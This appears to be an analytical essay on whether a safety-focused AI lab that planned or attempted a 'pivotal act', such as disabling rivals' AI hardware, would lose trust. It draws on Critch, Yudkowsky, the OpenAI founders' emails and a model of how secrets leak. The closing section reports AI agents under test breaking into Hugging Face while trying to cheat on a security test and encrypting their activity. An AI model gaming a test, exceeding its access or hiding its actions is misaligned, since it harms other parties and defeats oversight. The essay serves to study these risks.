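# How an exposed pivotal-act plan or attempt would damage trust in safety-minded AI actors

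## Pivotal acts and the actors expected to attempt them

In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is a single large action by one actor that moves humanity off a dangerous path. The usual example is a laboratory that develops very powerful AI first and uses it to stop every other advanced AI project. Some people who worry about AI catastrophe think nothing less would prevent it. Critics argue that if a safety-focused lab attempted such an act, or was found to be planning one, it would discredit itself and its allies, provoke a government crackdown and spoil the chances of a treaty. The strength of this objection depends a good deal on how one defines a pivotal act, trust and exposure.

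### The term and its scope

The term comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the entry dates from 2015, but the phrase began to spread only around 2020, and spread faster after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, released a series of conversations in 2021.

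Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Before November 2021, "pivotal" covered any world-changing event, good or bad, including an AI taking over the universe. An editor then narrowed the entry to beneficial events because people already used the word that way in conversation.

The bar for a pivotal act is very high. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market wouldn't qualify, since neither changes how the arrival of superintelligent AI turns out. Arbital compares the situation to dealing through a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, with red aces good and black aces fatal. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but wouldn't qualify. The definition is deliberately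 strict because researchers could otherwise stretch the word to cover whatever they already wanted to work on.

This definition doesn't require force. One candidate act is to enhance human intelligence far beyond its present range. Another is to have a limited AI upload fifty researchers and run them at ten thousand times normal speed, which would give them time to work on alignment. Neither would damage anyone's property. But Arbital's candidates also include preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, and most of the dispute over pivotal acts is about that one. The argument about lost trust concerns plans that would threaten other labs, such as disabling their data centres, rather than plans to enhance human intelligence, which might only puzzle them.

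### Why one safe project might not be enough

The acute risk period is the time when some AI project could cause a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. (The wiki entry *Acute Risk Period* uses the term more broadly, to include nuclear war.) A pivotal act, as the term is used here, is one that ends this period.

The best-known argument that a pivotal act is needed comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI. If a careful lab builds a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, that does not make anyone else's system safe. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that the necessary chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If all the large actors held back together,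 they would only delay this, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. On this argument, the leader has to use its lead while it has one. Yudkowsky gives no derivation for his estimates of two years and five actors. The argument has the same structure with other numbers, though a gap of twenty years would put far less pressure on anyone to act alone.

His standard illustration is "burn all GPUs", in which an AGI builds nanomachines that find and destroy every GPU, the type of chip on which developers train and run most AI systems. When he gave the example, he said he doesn't think anyone should actually do this, because the nanomachines would have to work in a hopelessly complicated environment. He offers it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires, and he chose it partly because every real candidate he knew of was outside what people can respectably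 discuss. He therefore rejects this particular act but still has in mind one of roughly the same scale, so his disclaimer will not much reassure a rival lab that reads it carefully.

Yudkowsky rules out a smaller, gentler act, writing, "There are no pivotal weak acts." He argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous can do little that people cannot already do, and people cannot already stop every AI project in the world. An AI strong enough to stop them all would also be strong enough to kill everyone if its makers got it wrong. The argument is plausible but not a proof. It rests on the failure of people in his circle to find an exception and on his view that there is no reason for one to exist. If he is right, anyone who attempts a pivotal act must attempt something enormous.

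Many people accept that one safe project is not enough without concluding that it should carry out a pivotal act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that anyone who builds superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone, and calls for global enforcement by states. According to its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI has since 2023 sought an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), preferred a change that many people and institutions bring about together. In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used the premise to explain why it could not pause on its own, since less cautious developers would carry on; the post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* disputes that reasoning.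 The premise therefore implies that somebody must stop the others, but it doesn't settle who should do so or how.

### Safety-minded actors

A safety-minded actor is a lab, research group, campaign body or individual whom the public identifies with preventing AI catastrophe. Clear cases include MIRI, Anthropic and researchers such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who wrote publicly that he and others earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. The limits of the category have become less clear. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all called for slower development of increasingly capable systems. A broad definition could therefore include most of the leading American developers.

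The definition depends on reputation rather than sincerity, which is useful because people dispute whether these actors are sincere. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulation that would sideline competitors. It also reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus said the labs' talk of slowing down looked to him like marketing ahead of a stock-market listing. There is also some evidence of sincerity. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such a delay involves some sacrifice, though smaller-scale research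 continued during it.

One reason to expect pivotal acts from safety-minded AI actors is that the arguments for such acts come from their own circles. Another is that the temptation to act first is strongest for those who believe they are careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption": an actor convinced that its rivals' safety practices are worse than its own concludes that catastrophe is more likely unless it gets there first. The paper deals with racing to deploy AI, and sabotage would go further in the same direction.

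This kind of suspicion is nearly as old as the modern labs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever started OpenAI because they feared that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, would use AGI to become a "dictator". Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* adds that emails from a lawsuit support his claim. The founders reportedly feared that Hassabis would gain sole control, and nobody in that account accuses him of planning to attack a competitor.

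Some testimony also goes against the expectation. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch mainly objects that the intention alone does harm, but he also writes that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AGI labs to shut down other labs by force. The successful labs he had talked to, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to him to hold this view. This is one well-connected researcher's impression, and it is more than four years old.

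### What trust in such an actor consists of

Trusting a safety-minded actor here means expecting it to stay within agreed limits even when it could gain by breaking them. The idea comes from the study of international relations. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* gives the political scientist Andrew Kydd's definitions of trust, as the belief that the other side is willing to reciprocate cooperation, and of mistrust, as the belief that it would rather exploit one's own cooperation. Wheeler (2008) takes an objection to such accounts from the philosopher Martin Hollis. Someone who only pursues their own advantage will exploit others whenever they benefit from it, so trust has to involve a readiness to give up a gain. This is why the definition used here includes cases where the actor could gain by breaking the limits.

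A safety-minded actor may break its word because it believes that doing so would save everyone on Earth, rather than for money or market share. This makes the ordinary reassurances nearly useless. A nonprofit charter or a record of turning down profitable work may show that a lab isn't greedy, but a partner needs to know whether the lab would keep its word even if it concluded that the world depended on breaking it. A pivotal-act plan is direct evidence that it would not.

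The agreed limits may be laws, contracts or voluntary promises, and even the voluntary ones matter. Anthropic openly revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, but *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that walking back a soft promise has a downside even when the reasons are good. Some outsiders concluded that labs' safety commitments are worthless. Openly revising one's own policy is far less serious than sabotage, so trust can evidently suffer from much milder things than a pivotal act.

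Trust differs from approval. Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic seemed to be winning the fight for public opinion, helped by its dispute with the US Department of Defense, even though the department had designated it a supply-chain risk. A court then temporarily suspended the designation. The case shows that a lab can be popular while an institution it has to deal with doesn't want to work with it, though the designation doesn't show that officials expected Anthropic to break an agreement.

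Trust also differs from fear, and this confusion is easier to make because a frightened actor and a trustworthy one may behave identically for years. In 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors predicted that no state would manage to build superintelligence alone, since rivals would disable its program through cyberattacks or sabotage. They named this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports the prediction and the reply of several RAND experts, who thought the assumptions optimistic. Such restraint lasts only as long as the threat does. Only a lab so far ahead that nobody could punish it would be in a position to carry out a pivotal act, and nothing but its own willingness to keep to the limits would hold it back.

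Finally, people can fear an actor's power without having any view of its character. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the possibility that foreign governments would fear the United States if it alone had powerful AI, because of what that advantage might allow it to do. Exposing a pivotal-act plan would turn this general worry into a specific one about the actor's intentions.

### Discussing, planning, attempting and failing

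Talk of "pivotal acts" runs together four kinds of conduct that ought to draw different reactions.

Discussing such acts in public, as Yudkowsky does, doesn't commit anyone to attempting one. People outside safety circles discuss them too. Schmidt and his co-authors, for example, wrote openly about states sabotaging each other's AI programs. The published discussion probably understates how many people think a pivotal act is necessary. One commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* guessed that most of them keep quiet for fear of the reaction.

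An organisation is planning a pivotal act once it commits people, money or authority to preparing one, or decides the conditions under which it would carry one out. Readers find it hard to tell planning from discussion. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-run future, which it said needs a stable period for reflection, which in turn needs an end to the acute risk period. It thought the most likely way to end that period was for a well-run project with a lead in AGI, tight secrecy and "trustworthy command" to use its system for a small set of engineering tasks. MIRI added that it knew of no project that met these conditions. At least two readers mistook the list for MIRI's own organisational plan. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, MIRI replied that it had described what would least surprise it if things went well, and that it was not trying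 to develop AGI. Those readers followed MIRI closely enough to read its fundraising material, and hostile readers would be less forgiving.

An attempt means acting on something that belongs to somebody else, for instance by breaking into a rival's network. It fails visibly if other projects keep running and outsiders know who made the attempt. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people will notice.

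Exposure occurs when outsiders learn of a plan or attempt through a leak, an investigation, a lawsuit or the actor's own disclosure. Until then, the conduct may be wrong or dangerous, but it does not reduce outsiders' trust in the actor, because they do not know about it.

### Two test cases

In the leaked-plan case, a safety-minded lab's memo on disabling its rivals' computers becomes public before the lab acts on it. Outsiders must guess whether the leadership approved the memo, whether it described an intention or a last resort, and whether one employee wrote it as a thought experiment. The lab can deny or explain the plan, dismiss people or invite inspectors, and some of what it tells outsiders may be true.

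In the caught-attempt case, the same lab disables one rival's computers, investigators identify the lab, and the other rivals keep operating. The attack has a victim and shows that the lab was willing to act. The remaining labs can infer that they were probably next. The lab takes the blame without getting the safety it wanted, because the acute risk period continues and the world still needs another way to end it.

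If the argument about lost trust holds only for attempts that are caught, it is a reason not to attempt a pivotal act and fail, but it gives a lab little reason not to quietly keep a contingency plan. The argument applies much more broadly if it also holds for leaked memos, because it then affects what labs may write down and perhaps what their staff may say.

### The missing record

There is no documented attempt at a pivotal act. Cyprus Mail mentions AI agents that reportedly colluded and breached computer systems in 2026. Those incidents were failures of control and don't count as attempts, because nobody has shown that a lab sent the agents to stop its rivals.

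The absence of known plans or attempts is weak evidence about whether labs would be willing to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky argues that such an act requires an AI far more powerful than any that existed when he wrote, so labs could have been willing but lacked the means. They may also have kept plans secret.

It also means that most of the evidence about consequences has to come from analogies with companies, governments and movements that betrayed trust in other ways. None of them had an AI capable of stopping every competitor, and few could claim that human survival was at stake. These comparisons can give decent grounds for thinking that exposure would damage trust, but much weaker grounds for estimating how badly or for how long.

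## The argument that planning a pivotal act already does harm

No attempted pivotal act is on record, so the case against them has to start with how preparing for one affects a lab and its neighbours. Critch made that case in two posts, in April and June 2022. He argues that intending to shut down its rivals makes a lab less able to prevent a catastrophe, even if it never gets the chance to act. In the June post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that the side effects of planning a pivotal act might by themselves outweigh the act's benefit or prevent it from happening.

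The April post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, is about an institution that plans to use AGI to "forcibly shut down all other AGI projects". Critch uses "force" to mean violating private property or the norms of public communication, or threatening to, even if nobody gets hurt. The institution might hack its competitors and destroy their data, send out tiny robots to wreck AI hardware, or generate mass media campaigns that get competitors closed by legal means. It might also demonstrate one of these powers and tell competitors to shut down "or else". In *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, Critch still supports being explicit about existential safety, so long as it doesn't lead to "extremist actions", and links to the April post to explain what he means by that.

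### The harms Critch predicts

Critch first argues that a lab planning to attack its competitors must hire staff who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a very hostile stance towards the rest of the world. He predicts that such people will struggle to collaborate in good faith, and that other institutions will stop wanting to work with the lab or support it. The harm begins when the lab forms the intention, because that determines whom it recruits, possibly years before it has an AI to use.

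A lab that plans a pivotal act may lose some trust even if the plan stays secret, because partners can notice that the lab's people treat them as adversaries without ever learning why. Armies recruit for conflict and still have close allies, but they aren't usually planning to attack those allies. The lab would be planning to shut down other AI labs, which are among its natural partners.

The hostile stance also causes trouble inside a growing organisation. Colleagues no longer all know each other, and some leave for other institutions, so it becomes less clear who "us" is in "us against the world". When a new hire disagrees with the prevailing view, others start to wonder whether this person would defect on the plan. Critch expects the team to get along badly and be hard to manage. In June he added that, from a chief executive's point of view, developers who would violate other companies'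 property for the greater good might one day decide that it also required them to slip out with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against their own employer.

These two harms are more serious when more people at the lab know about the plan. Critch describes an institution built around such a plan. If only five executives know about a contingency memo and everyone else is an ordinary engineer, the plan will have little effect on recruitment or morale. The leaked-plan case is roughly like this, so the internal harms give less reason to worry about it than Critch's posts might suggest.

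He next predicts that a team that has spent years preparing to use a powerful technology will act rashly once it has it. The team will feel pressure to "finally make a difference", and to move before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves. This harm appears later than the others, once the lab has the technology, but it also comes from the planning, because an organisation that never planned to attack anyone would not worry about losing its chance to do so.

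The remaining harms come from how rivals react. If other companies believe that one lab means to stop them all, whoever gets to AGI first wins everything, including the power to apply its own theory of how to make AI safe. Critch expects them to race harder and take more risks. He also expects them to fear that a lab willing to invade their property might accidentally injure them while destroying their hardware. The June post adds the fear that the lab will do something drastic and destroy the world by mistake. Frightened companies may then try to "get there first" with their own pivotal act.

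Unlike the trouble with hiring and morale, these reactions depend on rivals knowing about the plan or at least suspecting it. They also add to an existing race, since AI companies compete for customers and investors whether or not they fear sabotage. A frightened company could also spend its money on security instead of speed. The direction of the effect seems right to me, but its size is unclear. Fear of a pivotal act might make a fast race slightly faster or much more reckless, and Critch offers no way to tell which.

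He knows the labs well, and his predictions are mostly plausible, but he labels them as predictions and offers no cases to support any of them.

### The full argument in five premises

Critch's posts contain a good part of a broader argument about trust, and other people supply the rest. It has five premises:

1. The plan or attempt becomes known.
2. Those who learn of it trust the lab less, and other safety-minded actors too.
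3. Governments restrict them.
4. States and labs become less willing to make agreements with them or on their advice.
5. Those agreements offered a better way out of the acute risk period than the pivotal act did.

The argument has some force even if not all five premises are true. The first two are enough to show that the lab would discredit itself. The argument can also hold without premise 3, because states and labs could still refuse to sign anything even if governments were lenient. But someone who thinks that extinction is likely, and that only a pivotal act would prevent it, would willingly sacrifice a good reputation to prevent it. Only premise 5 gives that person a reason to change course.

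The premises don't have to be certain either. A plan with a one in ten chance of leaking could be a terrible bet if the leak would wreck a treaty that was likely to work, but it might be a good bet if there was never going to be a treaty.

Critch says little about the first premise. He mentions that a lab's intentions would reach other companies through staff turnover "and other channels", but doesn't estimate how often. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* addressed attempts, and thought it important that if a private lab tries to stop everyone else from building AI, "they will notice and get mad at you". The commenter's main complaint was about Critch's wording, which Critch agreed to change and did.

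Critch argues directly for the first half of premise 2, that people would trust the lab less. The second half, that other safety-minded actors would suffer as well, comes from a commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. The commenter wrote that if many people in the AI safety community advocate a pivotal act, others become less likely to trust that community and cooperate with it. The commenter added that this would matter because people who want AGI to be safe need influence over its development, which requires a cooperative relationship with decision-makers.

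This claim is about open advocacy, so it applies even if nobody leaks anything. It is only an assertion, since the commenter names no decision-maker who stopped cooperating for this reason. Critch has a related worry about people who joke that some lab should "melt all the chip fabs". He thinks such jokes may badly frighten listeners who can't tell that the speaker is exaggerating, and he wrote partly to discourage them. Another commenter on the April post thought that people who urge pivotal acts on labs they have little influence over might do harm and achieve nothing.

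Neither post argues for premise 3. Critch notes that destroying other companies' chips would violate property laws and state boundaries, and he briefly mentions the dynamics between labs and militaries, but he doesn't predict a government crackdown. He comes closer to arguing for premise 4 when he says that other institutions won't want to work with the lab. That claim extends to treaties only if states would react as companies do and would also discount advice from people who had planned nothing themselves.

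He does outline an argument for premise 5. Several institutions and states could bring about a pivotal outcome in pieces. He thinks this would be safer, because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier, because the participants wouldn't keep alarming everyone else. He doesn't predict that it will succeed, and Yudkowsky and others replied that his alternative was too vague to compare with a pivotal act.

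Critch's alternative depends on trust. He suggests that a lab could show surprising AI capabilities to neutral, influential outsiders before anyone builds AGI, and that these outsiders would then help bring in regulation. But his list of forcible methods includes demonstrating a dangerous power and using it to bargain. The two demonstrations might look identical to an official watching them. The official will decide whether one is a warning or a threat based on what they believe about the lab, and someone who had read a leaked memo about disabling rivals would have good reason to see a threat.

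The more a lab needs other people, the more it loses by this. One commenter on the April post described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political help, and someone with unlimited political power would need no technical skill, but any realistic strategy needs some of both. Critch liked this framing. On this view, the argument about trust matters little for a lab that really could do everything alone, but it applies strongly to one that only thinks it could.

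### What the OpenAI founders' emails show about trust

Some evidence for premise 2 comes from the private emails of OpenAI's founders. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that emails from a 2017 power struggle came out through Musk's court case, and OpenAI (2024) published many of them to rebut his claims. The emails show how people who expected AGI reacted to the possibility of one person controlling it.

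OpenAI's founders first worried about DeepMind, which Google owned. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes this email and a February 2016 exchange in which Greg Brockman, another co-founder, asked Musk for guidance on pay. Musk told him to pay more. He also wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

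This is a small example of the racing that Critch predicts. Musk was afraid of what DeepMind would do with AGI, and in the same email he approved higher salaries to beat it. He based his fear on his impression of DeepMind's philosophy, not on any exposed plan to attack other labs.

By September 2017 the founders had the same suspicion of each other. They were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly, and that he would have a quarter of the influence on a sixteen-person board. On 20 September Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told him they feared he would choose to keep absolute control as the company got closer to AGI, whatever he intended at the time. They pointed out that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he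 said he hated the job.

Later in the email, they wrote that they shared Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and so thought it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator if [he] chose to". They didn't accuse him of wanting to become one. Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough, that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they made a firm commitment to stay, and that "Discussions are over". He resigned as co-chair the following February and in 2023 started a competing company, xAI.

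Pivotal acts raise a similar problem of trust. Musk had offered to limit his own power, but his partners didn't expect him to respect the limit once breaking it became worthwhile. It didn't reassure them that he had shared their stated aims and was paying for the project. A memo about disabling competitors' computers would presumably raise more doubt among strangers than this proposed board structure did among allies.

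The episode is limited evidence because the founders feared sole control of AGI rather than sabotage, and they also had ordinary things to quarrel about. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. They told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgment, because they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive and his stated reasons had changed. Two days later Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's who advised OpenAI, recorded Altman's admission that he "lost a lot of trust with Greg and Ilya", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. The founders were evidently losing trust in one another, and fear of a dictator explains only part of it.

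OpenAI also chose what to publish during a lawsuit, and fear for humanity is a more flattering motive than a fight over job titles. But Brockman and Sutskever wrote the email privately, seven years before OpenAI released it.

The emails also raise a problem for premise 2. The founders deeply distrusted DeepMind without any leak, and if AI labs already suspect each other of wanting to rule the world, a leaked plan has less trust left to destroy. I don't think this defeats the premise, because suspicion of DeepMind led its competitors to hire aggressively, which is fairly mild, and proof that a lab had planned to break into their systems could justify much stronger responses. But the leak wouldn't be to blame for all the hostility that followed it.

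The evidence points slightly against distrust spreading to other safety-minded actors. OpenAI's founders responded to their fear of DeepMind by starting another lab, for which Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". They evidently didn't think that a lab concerned with safety was bound to be untrustworthy. However, they were insiders who knew the people involved. A legislator who had met neither group might not distinguish between them.

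A later email, from Brockman to Musk in January 2018, bears on premise 4. Brockman wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". To keep it, he wanted OpenAI to stay a non-profit if possible, and to make clear that it wouldn't risk destroying the world in a close race. He also wanted it to give governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice", having often heard that they mistrusted recommendations from certain other companies. So at least one founder thought that influence over governments depended on trust, and that a company could lose that trust by appearing self-interested. Brockman doesn't discuss what would happen to a company that appeared to be planning an attack.

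### Whether an aligned AI would make the lab's attitude irrelevant

One commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* thought that Critch was worrying about the wrong thing. The commenter argued that if a lab builds an aligned AGI that acts on its own judgment, the system will choose whichever is best, a unilateral act or working through many institutions. If the AGI is instead a corrigible tool, meaning one that accepts human correction, the lab's staff will ask it what to do and learn from it if their view of unilateral acts was wrong. The lab's initial attitude to such acts would therefore be "largely irrelevant". The commenter added that since everyone can predict this, that attitude shouldn't affect the race between labs either.

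This is a reasonable answer to Critch's prediction about rashness. A team with an excellent AI adviser is less likely to do something stupid, provided that it asks for advice and listens, though Critch worries that the team will be in too much of a hurry to do so. But the rest of the harm comes before any such AI exists. The lab hires hostile people, alienates its partners and frightens its rivals while it is still trying to build one. If the rivals respond by cutting corners, they also reduce the chance that the first AGI will be aligned and able to give good advice.

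Someone in the same discussion replied that a pivotal process might prevent autonomous AGI altogether, or delay it until researchers have solved alignment. The original commenter accepted this possibility but doubted that a pivotal process could happen before a unilateral act with AGI becomes possible. That doubt may be justified, but it is an objection to premise 5 and doesn't affect the claims about lost trust.

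The prediction about the race is also too optimistic. A rival would be unconcerned only if it believed that the lab's AI was aligned and that the AI's advice would take the rival's interests into account, and it can't check either from outside. A rival that accepted the commenter's reasoning would also have grounds to fear every lab close to AGI, including those that had sincerely promised never to attack anyone. By that reasoning, each lab would change its mind if its AI recommended an attack, so such promises couldn't be the basis for an agreement.

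The advice would also depend on the lab's situation when it asked. Suppose the lab's plan had leaked two years earlier and governments had given up on a treaty as a result. An honest and competent adviser might then conclude that a unilateral act was the best option left. The lab could take this as proof that it had been right all along, even though its own planning had helped close off the alternatives.

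## Whether a plan or an attempt would come to light

Some of the harm Critch predicts inside a lab would happen even if nobody outside heard of its plan. The rest of the argument applies only if outsiders find out. The victim of an attack will want to know who did it, but a plan has no victim yet, so outsiders will learn of it only if somebody talks or a document gets out.

### Routes to exposure

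Outsiders could most easily learn of a plan from people who favour it. Yudkowsky has argued publicly for years that some kind of pivotal act is necessary, and in 2017 some of MIRI's own readers mistook discussion of such acts for planning. Open advocacy would also make an attempt easier to trace. If somebody disabled a lab's computers, investigators would presumably start with the organisations whose staff had advocated doing so.

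When a lab keeps its plan secret, departing staff are the most likely to reveal it. They may object to the plan or have fallen out with management, or may just mention it to a new colleague at a rival lab. Rivals could then know about the plan for years while the public didn't, which would be enough to start the race Critch fears.

Lawsuits can reveal things that nobody meant to make public, as Musk's did with the OpenAI founders' 2017 emails. A lawsuit could expose a plan even if the case were about something else. But somebody has to sue, the plan has to exist in writing, and the process is slow. The OpenAI emails came out seven years after the founders wrote them.

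A victim would investigate only after an attempt, but may then uncover the plan behind it. The lab could also report itself. It has little reason to confess to a plan nobody suspects, but after an attack it may prefer to admit responsibility before somebody else exposes it.

The leaked-plan case therefore depends on how well people keep secrets, and the caught-attempt case depends mostly on how well investigators trace attacks.

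### A model of how long secrets last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a simple model of how secrets come out. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a climate-change hoax would need so many participants that someone would have exposed it long ago, but the formula works for a secret of any size. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each of them has a probability p of leaking it in any given year. The chance that it has come out after t years is:

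1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

(1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep quiet for a year, so 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one doesn't. Grimes treats that second chance as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks happen independently at that rate, which produces the exponential. He counts blunders as well as deliberate leaks, assumes that a single leak exposes everything, and ignores the possibility that outsiders will discover the secret themselves.

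He estimated p from three scandals: PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic science at the FBI. For each, he used a generous figure for the number of people who knew and assumed that the secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, gives a p of about 4 in a million, and Tuskegee gives nearly the same. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives 2.45 in 10,000, about sixty times as high.

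For a plan that a lab keeps for five years, the formula gives these chances of exposure:

| Yearly chance that each person leaks | If 10 people know | If 500 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million (PRISM estimate) | 0.02% | 1% |
| 2.45 in 10,000 (FBI estimate) | 1% | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 38% | 99% |

With 500 people, the chance of exposure ranges from near zero at the top of the table to near certainty at the bottom. It depends almost entirely on p, the number people know least about.

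The formula also has a flaw, though it hardly matters here. It uses the chance of at least one leak in a year where it should use the average number of leaks, so its leak rate can never exceed one a year. Under the formula, even a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. Multiplying together each person's chance of keeping quiet in each year instead changes the 86% to 92% and leaves the 1% the same.

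Readers found a worse error within days of publication. As conspirators died off, the original equations lowered the chance that the secret had already come out, which is impossible. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic called the models flawed and the values that Grimes had put into them "completely unsupportable". Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the error in the equations by adding up the yearly rate over time instead of multiplying the current rate by the number of years.

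The table assumes that the number of people who know stays constant, so the correction doesn't change its figures. But staff leave labs, and they still know the secret after they go. Suppose 500 people know at the start, and each year 100 of them leave and the lab tells their replacements. With p at 1 in 1,000, the corrected formula puts the chance of exposure after five years at about 93%.

### Which leak rate fits an AI lab

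Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the fullest criticism of the model, points out that Grimes took all his cases from conspiracies that were exposed. Nobody can count those that stayed secret, so his estimates of p may be much too high.

Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions as conspirators. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the entire staff of the NSA, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme. Grimes did this deliberately, because a larger N gives a lower p and he wanted an estimate that favoured the conspirators. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a p of about 4 in 10,000, a hundred times his figure. The two problems push the estimate in opposite directions, and there's no way to tell from three cases which is bigger.

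The Tuskegee estimate is shaky for other reasons. Grimes starts counting in 1947 because, he argues, the study became unethical when doctors withheld penicillin. Hagen replies that it was unethical from its beginning in 1932, since the doctors deceived the men throughout. Counting all forty years lowers p from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million. The study was also never fully secret, since the researchers published their results in medical journals while it was running.

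Hagen's most useful criticism here is that a leak often isn't enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and little happened. Two NSA employees also raised concerns, without much effect. Snowden succeeded because he had proof. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972.

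A former employee who merely claims that a lab once discussed disabling its rivals' computers might get the same treatment as Klein. The memo in the leaked-plan case would be much harder to dismiss, although the lab could still call it a thought experiment. Rival labs would also need less convincing than newspapers or courts. Musk, for example, was ready to believe the worst of DeepMind without seeing any document.

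Grimes's head counts all come from government bodies, so choosing a p for an AI lab requires judgement. The PRISM figure is surely too low, because at 4 in a million, a secret shared by 500 people would last nearly 500 years on average, which is hard to believe of any workplace. The FBI figure comes from a group of about the right size, and Grimes regards it as a lower bound.

There are reasons to expect a higher rate at a lab. Unlike Snowden, an engineer who revealed a plan to attack other companies would not be giving away state secrets, and could probably find another job in the industry. Some of the engineer's friends might work for the intended victims.

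But people who know about such a plan may sincerely believe it will save everyone's life, so they would see a leak as a step towards extinction. Grimes accepts that the leak rate p depends on how invested people are in the secret, but adds that even committed people can let something slip. A rate of around 1 in 1,000 seems a reasonable guess for ordinary staff, with a lower rate for people who believe in the plan.

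The number of people who know is easier to reason about. A sensible lab would not show 500 employees a memo about sabotaging its competitors. If ten executives have read it, even a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives only a 5% chance of exposure in five years. But a lab that wants to be ready to act will need to tell engineers and security staff, and probably lawyers, and the total could eventually reach the hundreds. The plans a lab has taken furthest are therefore the most likely to leak. A memo that the lab never acts on is likely to remain secret, and it also does little of the internal harm that Critch describes.

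### How investigators traced the Hugging Face intrusion

An attempt leaves evidence on computers that the attacker doesn't own. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, nobody there intended the break-in, and the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Although this wasn't a pivotal act, it was an AI operation against another AI company, and investigators traced it in little more than a week.

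The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The company detected the intrusion through automated monitoring and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used AI tools to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, which would usually take days. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but didn't know which model the system used.

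The agents had encrypted some of their activity. Hugging Face later said that it had deciphered most of it and recovered about 17,600 actions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

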